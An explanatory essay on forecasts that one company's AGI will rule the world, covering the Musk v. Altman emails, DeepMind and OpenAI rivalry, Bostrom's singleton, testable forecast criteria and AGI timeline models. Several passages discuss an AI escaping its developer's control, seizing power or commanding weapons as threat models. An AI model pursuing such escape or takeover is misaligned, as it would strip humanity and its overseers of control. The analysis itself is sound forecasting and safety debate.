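# Forecasts that one technology company's artificial general intelligence will rule the world, and how to judge them

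## The claim, where it came from and who has made it

Since the mid-2010s, people inside and outside the AI industry have predicted that one company will build artificial general intelligence first, and that the company or its AI will then dominate the world. They most often name Google, which bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was founded in 2015 largely to stop the prediction from coming true. The prediction is hard to assess because it combines a date, a winner and a political outcome, and because people use its main terms loosely.

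### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, gave a strict definition in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, calling AGI "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". Elon Musk, testifying in 2026, gave a looser one, AI "as smart as any human", as Ortutay and O'Brien of the Associated Press reported in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). A system could do most office work and still not meet Hassabis's definition, so two forecasters who give the same year for AGI may be predicting different things.

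Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest.

Bostrom's book also introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out.

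The last term, singleton, is older than the book, though the book made it widely known. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain. Under this definition, a world democracy, a dictator or an AI could be a singleton.

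A power can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it to form a singleton. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. That may not have been a decisive advantage, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory and much of its army. But the United States proposed international control of the bomb rather than using it to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote him in the Security Council. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that much of what restrains people in this position would not restrain a machine. For example, most people refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not be so cautious.

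### Google, OpenAI and the emails

The best-documented case of the forecast comes from private emails made public by *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 25 May 2015 Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Altman's email.

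Musk told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI began with an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said called him a "specieist" for worrying about AI replacing humanity, according to Fortune (2026). Musk also testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which in his view then had all the money, computers and talent.

Altman's first plan for keeping AGI out of Google's hands, proposed in June 2015, was for a foundation to own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it. By March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was describing a different safeguard to a magazine's fact checker. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. That works only as long as nobody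 gets far ahead.

The most quoted line comes from an exchange about salaries on 22 February 2016. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not explain the phrase, which may refer to an AI, to Hassabis, or to a plan for a single research project.

A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby as writing that the company's co-founder Demis Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" scenario was the best shot at safe AI. Hassabis imagined an elite group of scientists in a secluded centre, working on nothing else. According to Windows Central, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, has said that Hassabis meant to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to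 work on the safeguards. This is a serious argument for a single project, because a developer with no rival close behind can slow down without being overtaken. The plan is about who builds AGI and includes little about who governs afterwards, but a competitor would understandably not find that reassuring.

In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive. On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, sent him and Altman a long email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* prints in full. They wrote that the purpose of OpenAI was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared Hassabis could create one, and that they feared it too. They said it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want to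 control the final AGI, but they replied that his conduct in the negotiation showed how much absolute control mattered to him. He had also said that their freedom to quit was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it, and resignations would have little effect. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough.

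The fear continued after the quarrel. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member close to Musk, wrote to him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. That December Musk told his co-founders that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". Both messages appear in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk also estimated DeepMind's and OpenAI's chances as percentages in 2016 and again in 2018.

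The emails are good evidence of what their writers believed, because they were private and because Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their main funder by sending theirs in 2017. They are much weaker evidence that the belief was correct. The writers were competing with DeepMind for staff, which gave them a reason to think the worst of it, and they took the step from building AGI to ruling with it for granted, with hardly any argument.

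### What Hassabis and Google have answered

Neither Hassabis nor Google appears to have replied directly to the charge of wanting one mind to rule the world. The closest thing to a reply from that time is a message sent to Musk on 2 January 2016. The sender's name is blacked out in the court copy, but Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of an article from The Verge, identifies him as Hassabis. He objected to OpenAI's promise to give its work away, writing that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous".

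Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who conceded much of it. Sutskever replied that if AI ability jumped suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should share less of its science as AGI came closer, and Musk agreed. Within a month of launching OpenAI to spread AI widely, they had accepted in private that they might have to stop doing so.

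Hassabis's later public statements do not support rule by one company. In February 2025 he said that the rules for AGI had to be international and that the matter was too important to leave to one group, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). In July 2026 he called for an American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in pre-trial testimony that Hassabis had told him the companies were in a race they could not pull out of.

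These statements are easy to make, and a man planning to dominate the world might make them too. But Hassabis, the person at the centre of the fear, has less direct power than he used to. In August 2026 he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that his successor at DeepMind reports to Google's chief executive. Anyone who still forecasts a Hassabis dictatorship has to explain how he would overcome his own employer's authority over him.

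### The claim in 2026

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave the jury the modern form of the claim. He testified that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage" and that its lead over everyone else would keep growing. He added that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Musk's lawyers had hired him as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, though he had criticised the race between the companies long before the trial.

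Russell's testimony did not go as far as predicting that a company would rule the world. A company can have a big and growing lead over its competitors and still obey the law, pay its taxes and lose in court. The press accounts also give no figure for how fast the lead would grow, and he had little opportunity to provide one. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, and she limited Russell's testimony after OpenAI's side objected, according to PoweredbyAI's *Elon Musk's only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. The jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and he vowed to appeal, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*.

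Companies have made much the same claim to investors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch deck from Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. The deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It refers to "companies" in the plural, so several firms could pull ahead of the rest of the world together without any one of them being dominant.

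### Three different claims

People who say that Google or OpenAI will rule the world may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them.

**The AI itself rules.** The company builds a system that escapes its control and takes over, so the company's leaders lose power along with everyone else. Bostrom set out how this could happen, without claiming that it must. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that it probably will happen the "extinction doctrine", because its holders expect humanity to die out or lose its power for good. Musk leans this way when he says that AI could kill everyone.

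**The company's leaders rule by means of the AI.** This is what Brockman and Sutskever meant by an AGI dictatorship, and what they said Musk feared from Hassabis. Kokotajlo has repeated this fear as the reason for OpenAI's founding, although he was not there at the time. This version requires the AI to stay obedient, so it and the first version cannot both be true. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the general view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. They quote several people who hold this view, but most of the quotations are about countries. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a nation that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes mainly about the United States and China. Anyone who applies their arguments to a company must also explain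 why its own government would not intervene.

**The company grows so large that it governs in practice.** It gains this power without seizing it, because it earns so much, and so many people and institutions depend on it, that governments can no longer refuse it. It is hard to find anyone who states this version in full. Musk came closest in January 2018, when he wrote that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, made a milder complaint after the trial, warning of AI products that lock the public in and of power in the hands of a few companies. This version is the least exotic of the three because it requires neither superintelligence nor a decisive strategic advantage. It is also the vaguest, because large companies already influence governments and there is no clear point at which influence becomes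 rule.

Some people reject the premise behind the first two claims and most of the third. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much of the work people do but gives nobody a weapon that beats all others, and leaves states and markets recognisable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for a view of this kind, that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up", though his company has since set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, considers apocalyptic warnings dangerous and says the AI chiefs who issue them have "a god complex". The third claim is the hardest to dismiss completely, and some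 who hold the replacement view expect AI to concentrate wealth and power to an extreme degree.

### Five questions for a judge

Whichever version a forecaster has in mind, anyone who wants to judge it has to answer these:

1. When will someone build AGI, by the forecaster's own definition?
2. Who will be first, and how many months ahead of the next developer?
3. Does the lead then grow, or do rivals catch up as they usually do with new technology?
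4. Can the leader turn the lead into rule, over governments that have armies, courts and control of the electricity supply?
5. How good is the forecaster, going by earlier predictions that events have already settled?

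## Stating the claim so that events can settle it

A judge cannot start on those five questions until the forecaster defines "ruling the world". "Google's AGI will rule the world" has no date and no threshold, so no event can prove it wrong. If Google is still an ordinary company in 2040, a believer can reply that its AGI will rule by 2050, or that it already rules and people haven't noticed.

### What a testable forecast contains

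A forecast that events can settle specifies an actor, an event that outsiders can observe, a threshold, a date, a source for judging the outcome, and a probability. The resolution criteria are the written rules that set out all of these except the probability.

A bet on American economic growth, with $240,000 on one side, shows how much care good criteria take. The side that expects fast growth wins if real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Official government statistics settle the bet, so neither side controls the numbers. Because the comparison is with the previous peak rather than the year before, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count as fast growth. The fast-growth side puts up one dollar against every four, which implies a 20% probability that it wins.

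Disputes over forecasts often start with a word that seemed clear. In 2021 the betting site Polymarket had to decide whether New York City had "fully" reopened by 1 July. It decided that the city had, and people who disagreed argued their case in public. "Rule the world" is much vaguer than "fully reopen". The rules for settling a question can also matter more than the forecaster's knowledge of the subject. One reader of a 2026 forecasting contest put the chance of an AI song reaching the top 20 anywhere from about 5% to 80%, depending on what counted as an AI song.

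In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes forecasting questions in bulk. To build it, they had to spell out what makes a question clear. Their checklist covers the terms, the cutoffs and the deciding source, and it includes a test anyone can use, which is whether ten readers would agree on the answer.

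### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a stricter test. A question passes if a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading could say whether the event happened, without first asking what the question meant. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor who helped found decision analysis, set out this test in 1988. In his later teaching, he gave the clairvoyant perfect knowledge of all past, present and future events, but no judgement.

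The test is useful here because the clairvoyant exercises no judgement. The clairvoyant could tell you Alphabet's profits in 2040, the text of every law and the position of every soldier, and still not know whether they amounted to ruling the world. "Dominate" and "take over" fail the test for the same reason. "Own more than half of the world's AI chips on 31 December 2035" comes much closer to passing, though "AI chip" would still need a definition.

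A question can pass the test and still leave out the event that matters. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) contrasts the clairvoyant, who answers only the question put to him, with a psychic, who can answer an open-ended one. The clairvoyant can tell you whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a psychic who is asked whether anything strange will happen might tell you that your opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air. A company might likewise come to rule the world in a way that nobody had thought to ask about, and the answer to a clear question would then be no even though the company ruled.

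The usual way to test a broad claim is to ask several narrower questions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, said in a class published by Edge (2015) that tournament questions have to be "micro" for anyone to resolve them rigorously. He proposed covering a big question with a cluster of small ones, but claimed only "some evidence" that this works.

### Two questions that come close

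The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions close to the claim. Both belong to *Five Years After AGI*, a series of 33 questions that opened in July 2024. In the announcement, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser complained that the heads of AGI companies seemed deliberately vague about whether their companies would have a lot of power or all of it.

One question is whether a single AI company will dominate the world economy five years after AGI. The other is *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). The forecasts have changed over time.

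| Date | A single AI company dominates the world economy | An AI company is a military power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 7% (32 forecasters) | |
| February 2025 | 7% (54 forecasters) | 10% (55 forecasters) |
| July 2025 | 3% (58 forecasters) | |
| November 2025 | 6% (70 forecasters) | 6% (59 forecasters) |

Few people made these forecasts, so a swing from 7% to 3% and back to 6% within a year looks more like noise than a real change in opinion. The forecasters also disagree a lot. In October 2024 the mean on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* was 14.1%, twice the median, so a minority must have thought dominance far more likely than the rest did. In February 2025 the range on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024) was 5% to 26%.

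Each percentage applies to the resolution criteria beneath its question. Anyone who quotes the number should read them first, because "dominate" and "military power" both fail the clairvoyance test as worded in the headlines. Even the most precise definitions would leave out much of what people mean by ruling.

A company could dominate the economy and still have to obey a government. The United States has the world's largest economy but cannot tell China what to do, and a company, unlike a country, has a government above it that can tax it, split it up or nationalise it. Conversely, an AI that seized power might wreck the economy in the process, leaving its maker without economic dominance. The word "single" also excludes the outcome in Anthropic's pitch deck, where several companies get far ahead of everyone else together.

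Military power is closer to what governments would fear, but many countries have it and none rules the world. A company that built drone fleets for the Pentagon would be very important militarily but would still take orders from a president. If an AI escaped its developer and took command of weapons, it would be odd to call the developer the military power.

The timing causes further problems. A company might dominate in the third year after AGI and lose that position in the fourth, or it might not dominate until the eighth. Both questions close on 1 January 2036, so the schedule works only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. In early December 2026, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* was 15 April 2030, which leaves little room for delay.

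Unless a question states otherwise, the series also assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction. The organiser put the chance of doom at around 60%. For someone with that view, the 6% applies only to the remaining 40% of possible futures. The organiser advised readers to defer to the crowd on short-term geopolitics, but to examine the forecasters' reasoning on certain long-term questions before giving their numbers much weight. That is good advice here, because the two figures of 6% show little more than that a few dozen interested people think company rule unlikely.

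### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

Both questions start their clock at AGI, so a change in the definition can turn a yes into a no. Metaculus's criteria for "general AI" are among the most detailed in use. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, gives them in full. A single unified system must be able to:

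- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges, who can use text, images and audio, do their best to expose the machine;
- control suitable robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question-and-answer test by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
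- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

The question resolves yes on the date of the earliest of three events: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could do all this, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Developers can therefore set that date with their own statement if people find them credible.

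Google's definition is looser. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It has no model car requirement, list of tasks or pass mark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) scores several families of AGI definitions on whether an adjudicator could apply them, and gives this kind of wording mostly low marks. A claimant can pick the tasks, and can choose which humans to compare the machine with after seeing how it performed.

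The choice of starting point can decide whether a forecast comes true. In October 2026 forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI, an easier standard, in September 2027 and general AI in November 2030. Suppose they are right about both dates, and one company comes to dominate the world economy in 2034 and stays dominant. A forecast that this would happen within five years would be wrong if the five years began with weakly general AI, because they would end in September 2032, but right if they began with general AI, because they would end in November 2035.

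A definition of AGI may be hard to meet and still test the wrong abilities. In a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bettors gave a 76% chance that the system that meets Metaculus's definition will not deserve the name AGI. That figure means little because so few people have bet. The market creator's rough standard is whether anything fundamental stops the system from, for example, running a company or fighting a war. For a forecast about ruling the world, those two abilities are a much better test than assembling a toy Ferrari, which Metaculus requires. *Pathways to AGI* reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann would look for the point at which AI passes an "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by money, which makes sense for a forecast about economic dominance.

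Secrecy is a harder problem, because a company that meant to take over the world with its AGI would have good reason to keep it in-house. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a measurable definition, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. But a system counts only if customers outside the company can use it and someone announces its score within six months of release. Metaculus's question likewise requires a public description. Under these rules, a secret AGI might not count until too late.

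Agreeing on a definition won't produce agreement about the forecast, but it lets both sides know that they disagree about the future and not about the meaning of a word. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adopted the strict definition used by the judges it was addressed to, which was AI that people can quickly train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". The paper put the probability by 2043 at less than 1%, while the judges' own estimates ran from about 10% to 45%.

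### Rewriting "Google's AGI will rule the world"

The following questions restate the slogan in terms a judge could apply. Each asks about Alphabet, which here means Google's parent company, any successor, the people who control it, and any AI system it has built, even one that no longer obeys it. This definition covers rule by the company's leaders and rule by the AI itself. The deadline for every question is 31 December 2040. A believer who expects a later date can change the deadline, as long as the new one is also in writing.

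The claim deliberately leaves out the term AGI, because if Alphabet came to govern the world, people would care little whether its software had met a particular definition. A forecaster who wants to attribute the outcome to AGI can add that as a condition, but would then have to define the term.

**Economic dominance.** Will Alphabet's value added exceed 25% of world GDP in any calendar year up to and including 2040? Value added here means operating profit plus staff pay and depreciation. Revenue would exaggerate the company's size because it includes money that goes to suppliers, and the share price would reflect investors' hopes. An accounting firm that both sides have agreed on calculates value added from Alphabet's audited accounts. The figure for world GDP is the World Bank's estimate in current dollars, as it stands at the end of 2041.

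A quarter of world output is roughly what the United States produces today. Alphabet's 2024 revenue, about $350 billion, equaled around 0.3% of world GDP. A stricter forecaster could ask for more than half, so that the company would produce more than everyone else combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* discusses that outcome mainly for countries and describes it as less likely for a single company.

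**Power that governments cannot overrule.** By the deadline, will Alphabet have openly disobeyed a final order of the highest court or the legislature for 365 days in a row, in the United States and in at least two others of the world's five largest economies? The days count only while Alphabet is still operating in that country and after its government has tried to enforce the order. Requiring a final order excludes the years that large companies spend on appeals. Requiring an attempt at enforcement excludes orders that a government quietly drops, and requiring continued operation excludes a company that avoids an order by leaving the country. The United States must be one of the countries because it has the most direct power over Alphabet.

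Five retired judges from five countries decide the answer by at least four votes, using court records and reports from the news agencies listed in the criteria. The parties choose the judges and their substitutes at the start, before anyone knows which answer each party will prefer.

This question could miss a company that ruled quietly because so many people depended on it. If no government dared to give the company an unwelcome order, its power would go untested and the answer would stay no. The criteria could also allow a yes if the judges found that governments had abandoned laws because Alphabet threatened them. That would cover some of these cases, but it would also bring back the judgement that the clairvoyance test was meant to remove.

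**World government.** By the deadline, will Alphabet have held final authority for a full year over countries with at least 90% of the world's people? The authority counts if treaties or constitutions grant it. It also counts if those countries' governments have followed Alphabet's orders on war, taxes and lawmaking, and no government's open refusal has lasted 90 days. The same five judges decide the first case from the published texts and the second from the governments' conduct. This is close to Bostrom's singleton, except that the 90% threshold allows the answer to be yes even if one small country holds out.

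The outcomes get more extreme, but a company need not pass through them in order. An AI could seize power in a week even if its maker had never earned a quarter of the world's income, so each question needs its own probability. "Google will rule the world" becomes a forecast that others can argue with only once the forecaster answers each question with a number, such as 15%, 4% and 1%.

### When a yes would leave nobody to judge

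If the answer to the world-government question turns out to be yes, it may never be recorded, and better wording cannot fully fix this. The judges may be dead, frightened or working for the winner, and nobody may be free to publish the result. Since a no can be judged and published as usual, a forecaster who always gives a probability close to zero will look good in every future in which forecasts are still scored.

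This is a reason to distrust very low forecasts for the most extreme outcomes. In October 2026, the 168 forecasters on Metaculus's question about whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI put the probability at 1%, far below the organiser's 60% for doom. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and the gap may be honest disagreement. But a forecaster who privately agreed with the organiser, and cared only about points, would also have entered a probability near zero.

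Betting on the forecast has the same problem. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of advanced AI, but conceded that the bet could not work for anyone certain that doom or utopia would soon follow. One remedy is for the doubter to pay the believer at the start, and for the believer to repay a larger sum if the date passes and the world carries on. The believer then benefits from being right by having the money to spend beforehand, but the doubter has to trust someone who expects never to have to repay it.

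A better remedy is to look for indicators that would appear before the takeover, while courts and statistical offices still function. The economic question above is one. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) is another, and in October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance that it would no longer hold. Without deterrence, some governments would lose their strongest means of resisting, although a government's own AI could end deterrence as easily as a company's. Other events would be evidence against company rule, such as the US government taking control of an American AI company or project. In November 2025, 80 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20% chance of that happening before 2029.

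An indicator is useful only if it would change the forecaster's estimate much. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that Alphabet will defy governments at 10% if its value added passes 5% of world GDP by 2032, and at 1% if it does not. That indicator is worth watching. If the two figures were 3% and 2%, it would hardly be worth writing criteria for.

Such pairs are conditional questions, which count only if a stated condition comes true. For example, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* is about whether world GDP will jump by 30% or more in a single year within 15 years of such AI arriving. In December 2024, 166 forecasters put the chance at 59%. People who disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive can still compare their answers to this question. *Superforecasting in a nutshell* describes a version for people with a decision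 to make, who compare the chance of an outcome under each option. A government could compare how likely a company is to defy it with and without a licensing law.

The condition also has to pass the clairvoyance test, and if it never comes true, nobody learns who was right. A gap between the two answers doesn't prove that the condition causes the outcome, because a world in which Alphabet earns 5% of global income would differ from ours in many other ways, and some of those differences might be the cause instead.

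For questions that no future event can settle in time, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes having forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements. An organiser could ask forecasters today what probability a panel of specialists will assign, in a year's time, to Alphabet ruling the world, and score the answers when the panel reports. Forecasters would then get quick feedback and could no longer rely on never being scored. But this method rewards them for predicting what the panel thinks, so if the panel is wrong about Alphabet, the highest-scoring forecasters will be wrong too.

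## Judging the date given for AGI

Most forecasts that a company will rule the world start from a date for AGI, and in late 2026 those dates ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. Forecasters use four main methods to set the date. Some extrapolate a measured ability, which assumes that the trend will continue and that the test covers the abilities that matter. Some model the automation of AI research, which assumes that AI good enough to do that research will soon be good at everything else. Others survey experts, which assumes that people who know a field can forecast it. Still others combine forecasts from a crowd, which assumes that individual errors mostly cancel out.

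### Extrapolating what AI can already do

The best-known measurement is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the human time, and find the point where the chance is 50%. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to the expert's working time, not the model's. The model fails half the tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't mean that anyone should trust it with ten-hour jobs.

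In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

If the trend continues at its current pace, a horizon of 27 hours would reach a working month (167 hours) in September 2027, after about 2.6 doublings, and a working year (2,000 hours) in October 2028, after about 6.2. But nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even to replace a company's programmers.

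The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with an allowance for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

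However, the same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025, so this effect distorts the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

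It is much less certain that skill at METR's tasks carries over to other work. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Running a company or a government involves many decisions that a computer cannot check. METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

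In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If AI were improving at real work as fast as on the tests, a factor of 33 would amount to five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean the delay is too. His comparison is rough, because he inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, but it is still a good reason to add a year or two to any date taken straight from METR's chart.

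### Modelling the automation of AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Until August 2026, the group based this date on METR's time horizons. It now prefers to base it on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

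The simplest form of the model needs only three numbers. A programmer with no AI works at 1x speed, so AI's contribution is the speed-up minus one. Lifland and colleagues assume that this contribution doubles every fixed number of months, which gives the formula

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2x, a speed-up of 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. AI's contribution is the speed-up minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

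All three numbers are partly guesses. For the present speed-up, Kokotajlo had two sources, a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4x. METR thought its own result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The doubling time also rests mainly on Anthropic's surveys. They put the speed-up at 1.25x for one model and 4x for another that came into use seven months later, so AI's contribution grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The later model was unusually strong, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. The surveys are not quite comparable, since the 1.25x comes from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. People may also overrate how much a tool helps them.

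The table reruns the formula with other numbers.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.3x | 5 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 2x | 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.3x | 8 months | 48 months | August 2030 |

The top row takes Anthropic's surveys at face value, apart from the correction. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) derived the 1.3x in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* from a survey at OpenAI. The median researcher there would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. This figure covers research work as well as coding, and it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it probably understates AI's total contribution. The eight months is an arbitrary slower pace.

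Reasonable inputs thus give dates more than three years apart. The doubling time affects the date most, because it multiplies everything else. The speed-up needed has little effect, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

In the full model, AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the doubling time shortens as the Automated Coder gets closer. The model also accounts for the growth of compute and the time needed to train each new model. Lifland and colleagues ran it in three versions, based on programmers' speed-up, METR's time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the group admits that its members may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The agreement is therefore weaker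 evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same date.

The authors then adjusted the results for whatever they thought the model left out. Eli Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the group's previous model, and he thinks that earlier adjustment was right.

| August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
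|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together and share a model, yet Kokotajlo is 90% sure that the Automated Coder will exist by about 2030, while Lifland gives a 10% chance that it still won't exist in late 2070. Anyone who quotes "the AI 2027 team's date" should therefore name the forecaster. The dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

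### The revision of November 2026

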